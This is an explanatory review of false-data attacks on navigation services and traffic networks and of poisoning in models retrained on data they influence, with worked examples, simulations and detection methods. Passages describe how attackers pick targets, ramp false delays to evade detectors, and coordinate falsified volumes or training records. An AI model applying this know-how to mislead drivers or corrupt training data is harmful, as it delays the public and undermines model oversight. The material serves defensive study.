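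A very large false delay on the shortcut does no harm here, because once all ten drivers have left it, there is nobody left to divert. But on the two parallel roads in the earlier example, a large false delay kept pushing drivers onto the slower road.

An honest service could not hold traffic at 105, because with the drivers split between the outer routes, anyone who took the shortcut would need only 3 units instead of 3.5. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) cites a proof that when each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, recommendations that no driver has a reason to disobey can only reproduce the user equilibrium. False data can do better because drivers then don't know which route is faster.

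The two lines of work reach opposite results mainly because their attackers have different goals. The attacker in the evacuation study searches all 76 links for the falsification that best balances harm against stealth. An attacker who wants cars on one road ignores total travel time, which may rise or fall as a side effect. Yang and colleagues describe their example as carefully crafted and do not estimate how often a real attack would help.

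The gain also might not last. A driver who tried the shortcut would find it quick, and if the service accepted the travel time from that driver's phone, it would send others back to the shortcut until the total returned to 120. If nobody tried it, the false delay could persist, as in the lock-in cycle of Storch and colleagues.

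## Simulated attacks in which drivers only partly comply

Pan and Zhu's poisoned equilibrium assumes that every driver follows the falsified data, but some drivers ignore alerts, distrust the app or know a better road. Surveys roughly indicate how many would comply, and simulations show that the damage also depends on what the non-compliant drivers do.

### How many drivers say they would obey

Waniek, Raman and colleagues (2021), in *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks*, studied false information that reaches drivers by text message or road sign, without a navigation service. They recruited 3,301 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, and showed them a text message that reported an accident and asked drivers to use other routes. On a scale from 0 to 10, 89% rated their likelihood of complying at 6 or higher, but only 55% rated their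 likelihood of forwarding the message to friends that high. Another 1,000 people saw a picture of a sign announcing a closed road ahead, and 97% rated their likelihood of complying at 6 or higher.

A survey at Virginia Tech found lower compliance. In *A Risk Based Approach to Intelligent Transportation Systems Security*, Bakhsh Kelarestaghi (2019) asked drivers in ten US states and Washington, D.C., how they would react to messages that a hacker could put on an electronic road sign. Of about 4,300 drivers with usable answers, 64% said they would probably change their route because of heavy traffic after an accident, and 67% because of a road closure due to police activity. More than 80% said they would divert if the message reported a terrorist attack downtown.

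Both surveys used Mechanical Turk, and both percentages for a closed road count everyone who chose an answer above the midpoint of the scale. The gap between 97% and 67% may therefore come largely from the wording of the signs. The gap also shows how uncertain any single compliance rate is. Respondents could say yes without having to take a detour, and Waniek and colleagues acknowledge that people may overstate their willingness to act.

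Bakhsh Kelarestaghi cites a field study by Erke and colleagues in which a sign announced a closed section of road and recommended an alternative. Almost all drivers avoided the closed section, but only 20% took the recommended route. The British motoring organisation RAC asked drivers who don't follow diversion signs what they do instead. According to RAC's *Drivers say ‘road ahead closed’ signs are ‘uninformative’*, 70% rely on local knowledge, 52% follow their satnav and 34% drive on in the hope that the closure is on another road.

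Drivers who leave a road but choose their own detours do less harm than drivers who all take the same detour. In the earlier example of a false closure, 500 drivers moved to road B, and the drivers on B lost about 60,900 vehicle-minutes. If the 500 had spread evenly over five roads like B, the loss would have been about 25,500.

A fake sign may also slow traffic near it. *The Impact of Potentially Realistic Fabricated Road Sign Messages on Route Change* (2022), an article based on the Virginia Tech survey, reports that drivers who were more likely to change route were also more likely to slow down.

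### False alerts in a simulated Chicago

Because survey answers are unreliable, Waniek and colleagues tested compliance rates of 25%, 50% and 75% in a simulation of one day in Chicago, with more than 5 million trips on about 235,000 one-way street sections. The program divides each lane into cells that hold one car each and moves the cars forward second by second. A car must wait if the next street is full, so a queue can block other streets, an effect the BPR function cannot represent. The average simulated trip took 22.6 minutes, close to the 23.2 minutes calculated from a national driving survey.

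In the main attack, false alerts warn drivers away from ten street sections for the whole day. Drivers who comply avoid all ten, as if the streets were closed, and the others keep to their usual routes. The attacker chooses sections that lie on many of the shortest routes through the city, either anywhere in Chicago or only in the Loop, its central business district.

Concentrating the targets in the Loop caused slightly more congestion right beside them than scattering them did. At 75% compliance, the streets that gained traffic within 50 metres of a target carried about 6,500 extra vehicles a day when the targets were concentrated and 5,900 when they were scattered. At 100 metres, the increase was 2,300 for concentrated targets and 5,300 for scattered ones. But the concentrated attack affected traffic further away, up to 2 km from the nearest target. Waniek and colleagues suggest that targets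 close together may reinforce one another.

Changes in traffic volume do not measure how much time drivers lost. At 50% compliance, 9.3% of drivers had a longer trip and 7.3% had a shorter one, so about five in six had no change in trip time. When the attacker picked the ten sections at random, 5.5% had a longer trip and 5.6% had a shorter one. Severe delays rose much faster than compliance. The number of trips that took at least an hour longer rose from about 1,100 at 25% compliance to about 29,300 at 75%, which is still less than 0.6% of all trips.

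Waniek and colleagues also simulated the opposite kind of attack, in which a fake sale draws drivers towards a shop in the city centre. If 10% of the drivers who pass within a kilometre of the shop respond, about 20,000 vehicles head for it. This congests the streets around the shop, but trips that stay more than a kilometre away hardly change.

### What the other drivers do

A weakness of the Chicago simulation is that all drivers take the shortest route by distance and never change it because of traffic, so congestion does not feed back into route choice. Real drivers facing an hour's delay on a detour would look for another route, and a navigation app would suggest one. Waniek and colleagues left rerouting out because updating each driver's route even once a minute would have required more than 100 million route calculations for a single simulated day.

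As with the false delay in the two-road example, the damage depends on how the other drivers react. Suppose drivers now receive a false report that road A is closed, and everyone who believes it takes road B. The others either keep to their usual road or know the true travel times and choose accordingly.

| Share of drivers who believe the closure | Total if the others keep to their usual road (vehicle-minutes) | Total if the others know the true times (vehicle-minutes) |
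|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| 25% | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| 50% | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| 75% | 120,000 | 108,750 |
| 100% | 150,000 | 150,000 |

At 50% compliance, road B carries 2,000 vehicles if the other drivers stick to their habits. If they know the true travel times, those who normally use B switch to A, and B carries only 1,500. The Chicago simulation corresponds to the middle column, so it probably overstates the damage at a given compliance rate.

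The 25% row also shows why an attack can disturb many trips without raising the total. 500 drivers move from A to B, while the others keep to their usual road. The 1,500 drivers left on A each save five minutes, and the 1,500 on B each lose five. The nearly equal shares of faster and slower trips after the random attack in Chicago may have a similar cause, although equal shares do not guarantee that the time saved equals the time lost.

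### Why the best attack is hard to compute

There are roughly 10^47 ways to choose ten targets from 235,000 street sections. A clever method might not need to check them all, but Waniek and colleagues proved that finding the most damaging set is NP-complete. This means that no known method can find it for every road network in a time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. The problem is still NP-complete in a much simpler model, where a trip's length is the number of streets on it and cars do not delay one another.

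A related problem is to find the fewest targets that cause a chosen amount of disruption. No efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the smallest number unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

These proofs give cities little protection. They concern the hardest networks, and an attacker can cause trouble without finding the best attack, as the simple choice of targets in Chicago shows. The proofs also apply to defenders, who cannot efficiently compute the worst case to prepare for it.

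The best attack also depends on how disruption is measured. The proofs use the average of 1/T over all trips, where T is a trip's duration, and the attacker tries to minimize this average. By this measure, stretching a trip from 10 to 20 minutes does six times as much damage as stretching one from 60 to 120, so the best attack may not be the one that adds the most total travel time.

### Obedience when the data are honest

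High compliance with route advice can cause problems even if nobody falsifies anything. In 2017, navigation apps sent so many drivers from congested highways through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, that residents could not get out of their driveways. Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues cite this case in *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities* and simulate rising adoption. They reconstructed typical trips in Florence, Milan and Rome from GPS records and obtained routes for those trips from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. They raised the share of drivers who follow a service from zero to 100% in steps of ten points. The other drivers took randomly altered versions of the fastest route.

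At low adoption, traffic used slightly more street sections than without a service. At full adoption in heavy traffic, it used 12–14% fewer in Florence, 4–7% fewer in Milan and 10–14% fewer in Rome. The services tend to give everyone making the same trip the same route. As a result, the share of carbon dioxide emissions produced on highways and other main roads, which make up only about 6% of each network, rose from 18% to 36% in Florence, from 10% to 26% in Milan and from 26% to 34% in Rome.

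Despite this concentration, navigation services sometimes reduced emissions across the whole city. In heavy traffic in Florence, emissions were about 27% lower at 70–80% adoption than without a service, although the benefit shrank at higher adoption. In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom still reduced emissions by around 20% at full adoption. In Rome, the best average reduction was only 3.3%, and high adoption of Bing Maps raised emissions by up to 9%.

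To find the cause, Cornacchia and colleagues repeated the simulation on an artificial street grid. When all cars travelled between the same two points, emissions kept falling as adoption rose, even though the cars used fewer streets. But when two streams of traffic crossed in the middle, the reduction in emissions levelled off near full adoption. The cause was therefore app users on different trips meeting at the same junctions.

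The services in these simulations planned routes from typical past traffic, so they could not react to the jams their own routes caused. Live data would send some drivers elsewhere once the main roads slowed, so real traffic is probably less concentrated than in the simulations. Still, if most drivers rely on the same few roads and the same service, a false delay on one of those roads would affect more of them. Cornacchia and colleagues did not test such an attack.

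### An attacker trained by trial and error

Eghtesad, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Assessing False-Data Injection Attacks on Transportation Networks*, restore the feedback to the simulation. On the Sioux Falls network, drivers choose their next road at every junction according to the latest reported travel times. They can therefore avoid new congestion, but they all believe the false reports.

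The attacker is a program trained by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and learns which ones bring more reward. Here the reward is the number of vehicles still on the road, so the program learns to delay their arrival. At each step it can divide a fixed total of false delay among the 76 road links. Because learning all 76 amounts at once is difficult, Eghtesad and colleagues split the network into four districts, each with its own program, and trained another program to divide the false delay among the districts.

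In the study's results, the trained attacker did 10–50% better, depending on how much false delay it could add. Because of that dependence, the 50% increase in all drivers' total travel time given in the study's conclusion is best read as the upper end of a range. It is less clear whether the lower figures are relative to normal traffic or to simpler attacks.

Some simpler attacks reduced total travel time. They spread false delay across links according to how many vehicles planned to use each one, which relieved roads that were usually congested. A small false delay on the overused road A had the same effect in the two-road example.

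The simulation moves all vehicles with the same origin and destination as one block, and most blocks contain 100 to 500 vehicles. A false report that changes one routing decision therefore reroutes hundreds of cars at once. On a real road, some of those drivers would hesitate or choose differently, which would weaken the effect.

### Training an attacker and a detector against each other

Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, removed the limit on false delay. Their attacker has a different reason for restraint, because large falsifications are easier to detect. They also made the drivers' choices partly random by applying a logit rule at each junction, where C is the perceived time to the destination by a given road:

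probability proportional to e^(−θC)

The parameter θ sets how strictly drivers follow the reported times. Suppose two routes take equally long and a false report adds 10 minutes to one of them. At θ = 0.1 per minute, 27% of drivers still take that route, and at 0.5 per minute fewer than 1% do.

This randomness represents drivers who do not rely completely on the app, but it is a mild form of disobedience because every driver still chooses a route using the falsified times, and nobody knows the true ones. In the two-road example, informed drivers moved onto the road that others abandoned, but here there are no informed drivers to do so.

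A second program acts as the detector. It receives a short history of the same reported travel times that the drivers use and decides at each step whether to raise an alarm. A correct alarm ends the attack for the rest of the simulation. The attacker tries to maximise total travel time, and the detector tries to minimise

total travel time + C_f × number of false alarms

where C_f is the cost of one false alarm. Without this penalty, the detector could raise an alarm at every step and stop any attack at once. With it, an alarm is a gamble. Suppose that an undetected attack would cost drivers another 900 vehicle-hours and that a false alarm costs the equivalent of 100. An alarm is then worthwhile if the probability of an attack is above 10%. Late in the rush hour, when the attack could cost only 100 more vehicle-hours, the probability would have to exceed 50%.

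Training starts with an attacker that does nothing and a detector that never raises an alarm. A new attacker learns to exploit the current detector, then a new detector learns to catch the current attacker, and the process repeats. Both sides keep their earlier versions, and after each round an algorithm calculates how often each side should use each of its versions. The aim is to reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone.

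In a strictly zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, this equilibrium would also guarantee a limit on the damage that any attacker could do. Eghtesad and colleagues argue that their game is equivalent to a zero-sum game because the false-alarm penalty depends only on the detector. But an alarm counts as false only if no attack is under way, so the penalty also depends on the attacker, who can expose the detector to it by not attacking. The guarantee also requires both sides to find their best replies, but reinforcement learning only approximates these, so the "worst" attack in the results is the worst that the training found.

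### Separating false data from the congestion they cause

A detector that simply flags unusual travel times will also flag accurate ones, because false data also change how long trips really take. In the two-road example, a false delay of 20 minutes on road A makes the app show 40 minutes for each road, ten more than usual. The 40 minutes is correct for road B, but road A takes only 20.

An accurate app would show the same two travel times if 5,000 vehicles an hour were travelling instead of 3,000. One pair of times is therefore not enough to tell the attack from a busy day, but earlier readings can help. In a sudden attack, the reported time on A jumps first and the time on B rises as the diverted cars arrive, whereas on a busy day both rise as traffic builds up. An attacker who increases the false delay gradually could make this difference harder to detect, which is why Eghtesad and colleagues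 trained the detector against an attacker that adapts.

The tests of the detector used two computer-generated road networks and the Sioux Falls network. The table shows how much the strongest attack still raised total travel time above normal with the detector running, and how much better the detector did than the best alternative defence.

| Network | Junctions | Road links | Rise in total travel time | Advantage over the best alternative defence |
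|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small generated network | 6 | 16 | 35% | 4% |
| Larger generated network | 20 | 55 | 24% | 34% |
| Sioux Falls | 24 | 76 | 38% | 14% |

The figures in the study's conclusion don't match its results. According to the conclusion, the detector limits the rise to 34% and outperforms other methods by 22%. In the results, 34% is the detector's advantage on the larger generated network, and 22% is the trained attacker's advantage over the best alternative attack on Sioux Falls. The separate figures for each network are therefore more reliable than the summary.

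The comparison used an established statistical method that raises an alarm when recent travel times are improbable given past records. On the smallest network, training a detector against an attacker improved little on existing defences. The percentages also measure only travel time, so they do not show how often drivers or operators would face false alarms.

### Assumptions that raise or lower the damage

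In both studies, the attacker knows every vehicle's position and destination. Nobody outside the navigation company is likely to know this, so the results probably overstate the damage. The simulated drivers also never learn to distrust the app after a bad detour, whereas trust can change in Ka and Ukkusuri's day-by-day model.

Other assumptions make the attacks look too mild. The attacker can only make roads look slower, although making an overused road look faster can do more harm, as in the two-road example. In the simulation, a correct alarm also removes all false data immediately, whereas a real operator would have to find and replace the corrupted reports. Eghtesad and colleagues suggest falling back on historical averages or trusted sensors, but even a reported error can take hours to correct, as happened with the false closure near Wiesbaden.

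The detector in the 2026 tests also faced unusually steady traffic. The number of vehicles varied between runs by a reported 0.05%, compared with 5% in the 2024 study. Real traffic varies much more, and accidents or football matches can cause sudden jams without any attack. Eghtesad and colleagues expect a detector to learn to ignore such events, but their tests varied only the number of vehicles. If attacks are rare, most alarms will be false even if the detector seldom errs. With one attack in 1,000 days and a false alarm on 1% of the other days, there would be about ten false alarms for every attack.

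The effect of network size is harder to predict. A small network offers few alternative routes, so one false delay can affect many trips. A large network gives drivers more ways around a delay, but it also gives the attacker more roads to choose from. The rises of 35%, 24% and 38% follow no clear pattern by size, and three networks would be too few to establish one.

### Where to put trusted sensors

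Wired sensors exposed false phone data at single junctions in Wang and colleagues' tests, but a sensor's usefulness also depends on which road it is on. In the two-road example, a vehicle counter on road A would distinguish the attack from the busy day, because it would register 1,000 vehicles an hour during the attack and 3,000 on the busy day. A counter on road B would register 2,000 in both cases, so even a perfectly accurate one could not distinguish them.

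Yu and colleagues tested their method on the Anaheim network. The method groups attacks by the routing response each requires. They divided the network into 27 zip code areas and assumed that an attacker falsifies traffic volumes in one of them. In their model, a central planner chooses the routes to minimise total travel cost. The planner knows what an attack on each area would look like, but not which area is under attack.

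Attacks on most areas required the same routing, because the routes in question hardly passed through those areas. Only seven areas made a difference, and the 27 possible attacks formed five groups. Yu and colleagues place the sensors to make the two attacks from different groups that are hardest to tell apart as distinct as possible. If several placements do this equally well, they choose the one that makes attacks from different groups most distinct on average.

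Once the sensor readings arrive, the planner weights each possible attack by how well it explains them. A normal reading also helps, because it makes an attack on another area more likely. With sensors in five of the 27 areas, routing costs came close to the lowest possible. Placing the sensors at random could lead to much higher costs, depending on where the attack occurred.

The test was easier than a real attack would be. It included only eight routes between two pairs of places, and the planner could assign traffic to them without accounting for whether drivers would comply. True traffic on each road was half its capacity, while the false reports added an average of 30 times its capacity. An operator could reject such figures without any sensors. Smaller falsifications would be harder to tell apart from ordinary variation, so the planner might need sensors in more than five areas. Yu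 and colleagues also assume that the false volumes on different roads vary independently, but a careful attacker could coordinate them to resemble a real jam.

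## Retraining on data the model has changed: performative prediction

In most of the traffic cases so far, false data changed drivers' routes while the model processing it stayed the same. Many AI systems have a second, slower feedback loop, because engineers keep retraining the model on data that earlier versions influenced. For example, a video platform prominently displays the videos its model predicts people will watch. People watch them partly because they are prominent, and engineers then train the next version on the viewing records. An error in those records can therefore affect several successive versions of the model.

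*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides the usual theory of this loop. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the data that the model is meant to predict. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) notes the opposite effect, in which a forecast of light traffic on a road attracts drivers and so tends to be wrong.

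### Stable and optimal models

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues replace this source with a distribution map D. For every possible model θ, it gives the distribution of data that people produce once that model is in use. Here θ stands for the model's parameters, such as the weights in a credit score. Retraining then follows the rule

next θ = the model with the lowest average loss on data from D(current θ)

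where the loss measures how wrong the predictions are. A model is a stable point if this rule returns the same model. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest average loss on the data that it produces itself.

Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin that these can be different models. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) retells the example with loans. Suppose, for illustration, that applicants with a good credit history repay with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ, where 0.2θ is the model's own influence, and that the model predicts 0.5 + θ. For applicants with a poor history, the true probability is 0.3 − 0.2θ and the prediction is 0.5 − θ, so the average loss is the same in both groups. A bank that trains on data from before deployment gets θ = 0.2. Repeated retraining gives 0.24, then 0.248,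 and approaches the stable point at 0.25.

| Model | θ | Predicted repayment, good history | Actual repayment, good history | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before deployment | 0.20 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.194 |
| Stable point | 0.25 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.188 |
| Performative optimum | 0.33 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The optimal model has the lowest loss even though it overestimates repayment. Its high forecast raises actual repayment, and outcomes closer to certainty are easier to predict, so part of its low loss comes from changing people's behaviour.

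A bank can check whether its model is stable by retraining once on current data. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that finding the optimum is much harder because the bank would have to know what data every other model would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data never contradict the model. Retraining at a poisoned stable point also returns the same model, so stability is not evidence that the data are sound.

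### When retraining settles

Whether retraining reaches a stable point depends on three numbers. The first is the sensitivity of the data, ε. If two models differ by a distance d, the data they produce differ by at most εd. Perdomo and colleagues measure the difference between two datasets by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the records would have to move to turn one dataset into the other. The second number is the smoothness β, which limits how much the gradient of the loss changes when a record moves. The third is the strong convexity γ, the least upward curvature of the loss. A larger γ means that the loss rises faster as the model moves away from the best one.

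A difference d between two deployed models can thus change the data by εd, which changes the gradient by at most βεd. Retraining turns this into a difference of at most (εβ/γ)d between the next two models. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round brings any two starting models closer together, and retraining converges to a single stable point:

distance from the stable point after t rounds ≤ (εβ/γ)^t × initial distance

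At a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance to less than a thousandth of its starting value. The ratio sets an upper limit on the size of the loop gain k but does not determine its sign, so a self-fulfilling recommendation and a self-defeating traffic forecast can have the same ratio.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that none of the conditions can be dropped. At a ratio of 1 or more, retraining in some cases never settles. If the loss has no minimum curvature, this can happen at any sensitivity above zero. Abrupt responses can also prevent retraining from settling. If the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half, and 0 otherwise, retraining alternates between 0 and 1 for ever, and no stable point exists.

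With a limited sample in each round, the guarantee is weaker. The ratio must be below one half, and the model ends up only near the stable point. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues cite later work by Kabra and Patel, who found that under simple and practically relevant shifts, retraining can settle far from the optimum or never settle.

### Credit applicants who adapt

Perdomo and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated bank, using 18,357 real records from a public credit-scoring dataset in which 45% of the people had defaulted. The bank predicts default from ten features with logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. Applicants can change three of these features: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open and how many real-estate loans they hold. They lower each of these by ε times the weight the bank's model gives it, which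 makes them look safer but doesn't change whether they later default. The bank then retrains on the altered records.

The model settled within a few rounds when ε was small, but never settled when ε was large. In a version with only two features, the model swung back and forth, much as traffic does when the loop gain is below −1.

The theorem's limit turned out to be much stricter than necessary. The simulation used γ = 1,000/18,357, or about 0.054, and a β of at least 2, so the guarantee holds only for ε below about 0.027. Only one of the tested values, 0.01, met this condition. Perdomo and colleagues also tried a method that needs less computation because it takes a single gradient step in each round. It also converged for small ε, although none of the tested values met its theoretical condition. When the ratio is above 1, the theorem gives no guarantee, but the model may still settle.

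The experiment used real records but simulated the applicants' behaviour. The researchers chose the sensitivity, ε, and every applicant responded to the weights exactly and immediately. The results show how retraining behaves at a given sensitivity, but not how sensitive real applicants are.

### A bound on the damage from poisoned data

Suppose an attacker shifts the training data by at most δ in earth mover's distance in every round. Perdomo and colleagues do not treat this case, but a bound follows in three steps from the argument behind their theorem.

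1. Moving the training data by a distance w changes the gradient by at most βw. Because the loss curves upwards by at least γ, this moves the trained model by at most βw/γ.
2. The poison moves the data by at most δ, so it adds at most βδ/γ to the model's error in each round.
3. If the deployed model is already wrong by a distance e, people's response moves the data by at most a further εe. This adds at most (εβ/γ)e.

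Together these give

next error ≤ βδ/γ + (εβ/γ) × current error

This has the same form as the formula for loop gain, with k replaced by its upper limit. If εβ/γ is below 1, it follows that

long-run error ≤ (βδ/γ) / (1 − εβ/γ)

The error is the model's distance from the honest stable point. If the poison adds the same shift in every round, retraining settles at a new stable point whose error is within the bound. An attacker who varies the poison may keep the model moving, but cannot keep it beyond the bound. Without feedback, the bound would be βδ/γ, so feedback multiplies it by 1/(1 − εβ/γ).

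For the simulated bank, with ε at 0.01 and β at 2, the bound is about 58δ. It would still be 37δ if no applicant reacted to the model. If an attacker shifts the records by a tenth of a standard deviation on average, the bound allows a single weight to change by as much as 5.8. A change that large would multiply the estimated odds of default by about 330 for each standard deviation of the feature. A real attack of this size would probably change the weight far less, since the bound assumes the worst case at every step.

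### Estimating a mean that moves

The simplest case is a model that estimates one number, such as the average time that people spend on a website. Perdomo and colleagues use such an example to show that their condition is exact. In each round, the true average is a constant plus k times the last estimate. The best new estimate under squared loss is the average of the latest data. Here β equals γ, so εβ/γ is the absolute value of k.

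If an attacker adds 1 to every record in every round, the error follows the formula for loop gain, with a steady error of 1. The table shows the result after each round of retraining, starting from the honest stable point.

| Round | k = 0.8 | k = −0.8 | k = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 2.44 | 0.84 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 3.36 | 0.74 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 4.46 | 0.50 | −2.36 |
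| In the long run | 5.00 | 0.56 | swings ever wider |

At k = 0.8, people respond to an estimate that is too high by producing higher values, and the loop amplifies the error fivefold. At k = −0.8, they respond by producing lower values, and a little more than half of the original error remains. At k = −1.2, the corrections overshoot, so retraining moves away from the poisoned stable point, which still exists at 0.45.

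If the attacker corrupts only one round, the error fades as long as k lies between −1 and 1. At k = 0.8, an initial error of 1 halves in about three rounds and falls to 0.11 after ten. The errors over all rounds add up to 5, so the single poisoned batch causes as much total error as five equally poisoned rounds would without feedback. At k = 1 the error stays at its original size, and at k = −1.2 it grows to about six times that size within ten rounds.

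These calculations assume that the distribution map has no memory. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, the population in the basic theory reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. Real people form habits, so someone who started using a website more because of a wrong estimate may continue after the estimate changes, and the error would then fade more slowly.

### Why the error can stay far below the bound

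The theorem's argument gives the same bound of 5 for k = 0.8 and k = −0.8. The error reaches that bound when k = 0.8 but ends at a ninth of it when k = −0.8, because the bound depends only on how strongly people respond, while the actual error also depends on the direction of the response. In the two-road example with a loop gain of −0.5, a false delay first pushed 500 vehicles off road A, and the shift settled at 333. A bound of this kind would have been 1,000.

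Poison can also leave the quantity that the model learns unchanged. If the attacker adds 1 to half of the records and subtracts 1 from the other half, the average size of the shift is still 1, but the mean does not change and the error is zero. In a model with many parameters, the feedback may counteract changes to some and reinforce changes to others, so the error comes near the bound only if the poison pushes the model in a direction that the feedback strongly reinforces. An attacker who knows the system could look for that direction, but accidental errors would rarely match it so closely.

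Absolute error is not always the best measure of harm, either. Suppose the constant part of the mean is 10. With k = 0.8, the stable point is 50 without the poison and 55 with it. Without feedback, the poison would have changed the estimate from 10 to 11. The error is 10% in both cases, because the feedback multiplies the true signal and the false one by the same factor. If a platform only ranks its videos by their estimates, and k is the same for all of them, the feedback does not affect which video comes first. Decisions based on a fixed threshold are more vulnerable. For example, a bank that rejects applicants above a certain risk score would misjudge more of them if the absolute error grew fivefold.

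### Poison as a stable signal

This point affects how to read a more optimistic theory, Hardt's *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026). Hardt assumes that the outcome is partly a response to the model and partly a stable signal that does not depend on it, such as the quality of a video. He proves that retraining can recover the direction of this signal even if the model's influence is much stronger. If a click depends 90% on how prominently the platform displays an item and 10% on its quality, retraining eventually settles on quality.

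For very strong feedback, this requires a correction. One is regularisation, a penalty on large predictions that engineers normally use to stop a model from fitting noise. With a penalty of strength λ, the rule for the mean becomes

next estimate = (constant + k × current estimate) / (1 + λ)

A penalty of 0.5 turns a k of −1.2 into an effective gain of −0.8, so the swings die out. When only a ranking matters, engineers can instead rescale the model to a fixed size after each round. Hardt shows that this works for positive feedback of any strength but takes longer when the feedback is strong.

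A steady poison, however, doesn't depend on the model either, so in Hardt's equations it would add to the stable signal, and retraining would converge to the sum of the two. The penalty reduces the poison's effect, but it shrinks the true signal by the same factor. Retraining can therefore remove the effects of an early model's mistakes and of a single poisoned batch, but it can't distinguish a steady poison from the true signal.

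Hardt also allows the strength of the feedback to vary between inputs, which would let an attacker choose targets. A steady error of 1 grows to 10 where k is 0.9 and stays at 1 where people ignore the model. On a video platform, false viewing records might therefore do the most damage when they concern videos whose audience depends most on the platform's recommendation.

### Published results on corrupted data

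Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025), in *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study a reinforcement learning system whose policy, its rule for choosing actions, changes the environment in which it acts. In every round, an attacker can replace a fixed share of the records with arbitrary values. They prove that a robust form of retraining ends near a stable policy, under conditions that limit how strongly the environment reacts. The part of the error due to corruption is at most proportional to the square root of the corrupted share, so this bound doubles when the share rises from 1% to 4%.

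That result differs from the bound above, which grows in proportion to δ, the average distance the data move. If an attacker can change a few records by any amount, δ has no limit and the bound is useless. Pollatos and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the influence of extreme values. For each part of the gradient, their method finds the median, discards the values furthest from it and averages the rest. The method requires a rough estimate of the share of the data that may be false, which determines how many values to discard.

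They tested the method on a simulated agent that moves around an 8-by-8 grid, where the reward for entering a cell depends on how often the deployed policy visits it. With 1% of the records corrupted, ordinary averaging made the policy swing from round to round, and the swings grew with the size of the false rewards. The robust method was almost unaffected. Both methods got worse as the share of corrupted records rose.

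Large false rewards are relatively easy to discard, unlike the small, well-chosen changes in Wang and colleagues' attack on queue estimates. Pollatos and colleagues did not test such a careful attacker in their simulation. They also leave open whether the square root is the best possible guarantee or a result of their proof method.

A similar amplification can arise without an attacker. Engineers often cap the size of each training step, which can leave a steady bias in the model. *Clipped SGD Algorithms for Performative Prediction* (2024) proves upper and lower bounds on this bias and finds that it grows with how strongly the data respond to the model. The lower bound shows that this feedback enlarges the error in some cases.

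Some related work addresses different problems. *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (2024) protects against a wrong assumption about how people respond, not against false records of what they did. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) considers attackers who gradually misalign a generative model through public votes and rankings, without access to the company's systems.

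### Adding data that the model does not influence

In practice, only part of a model's training data responds to the model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, describe the data as a mixture in which a share α comes from sources the model does not influence. The ratio in the theorem then falls from εβ/γ to (1 − α)εβ/γ. If the original ratio is 1.6, retraining may never settle, but if half of the data comes from such sources (α = 0.5), the ratio is 0.8 and retraining settles.

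The same mixture would limit the damage from poison. In the mean example with k = 0.8, suppose half of the data comes from a clean outside source and the attacker can reach only the other half. The mixture halves both the poison and the feedback, so the long-run error is 0.5/(1 − 0.4), or 0.83, instead of 5. At k = −1.2, the swings disappear and the error settles at 0.31. Outside data thus act like wired road sensors, except that they dilute false records without identifying them.

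Lee and Zrnic also consider changes in the outside world, caused by seasons, new policies or market shifts, which move the stable point. Their bound on the extra loss from lagging behind grows with the total distance the stable point travels, divided by 1 minus the ratio. Strong feedback therefore makes it harder to guarantee that a model will keep up with genuine changes. Attackers who can corrupt the outside source and keep changing their false data can move the stable point in the same way.

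### How strong the feedback is in real systems

None of these works reports a measured value of ε for a deployed system. Hardt argues that the influence of real models is too large to treat as a small correction, but his split of 90% and 10% is an illustration. A value of ε would also be hard to interpret on its own, because it depends on the units of the data and the parameters. The loop gain is more useful because it compares one round with the next.

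Even detecting the feedback is difficult, because data change for many reasons. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) knew of no dataset in which anyone had detected a shift caused by a model's own predictions. They propose a test called CheckerBoard, which resembles Google's alternation of normal and altered routing. For a while, the system assigns predictions by a fixed pattern instead of using the model, such as "yes" for low values of a feature and "no" for high ones. It then swaps the two predictions. If records of a certain kind become more common whenever they receive a particular prediction, the prediction is probably the cause.

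On artificial data, the test worked better when each pattern lasted longer and the feedback was stronger. It raised false alarms in 0% to 20% of the runs without feedback. The main obstacle to using it is that someone has to act on arbitrary predictions. A video site could do this with a small part of its web traffic, but a bank could not reasonably grant loans according to a checkerboard pattern. The test is less disruptive if the real model handles most cases, but the feedback is then harder to detect.

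Hardt's theory offers a way to calculate k from three consecutive models without any artificial predictions. In the example of the mean, it is

k = (third estimate − second estimate) / (second estimate − first estimate)

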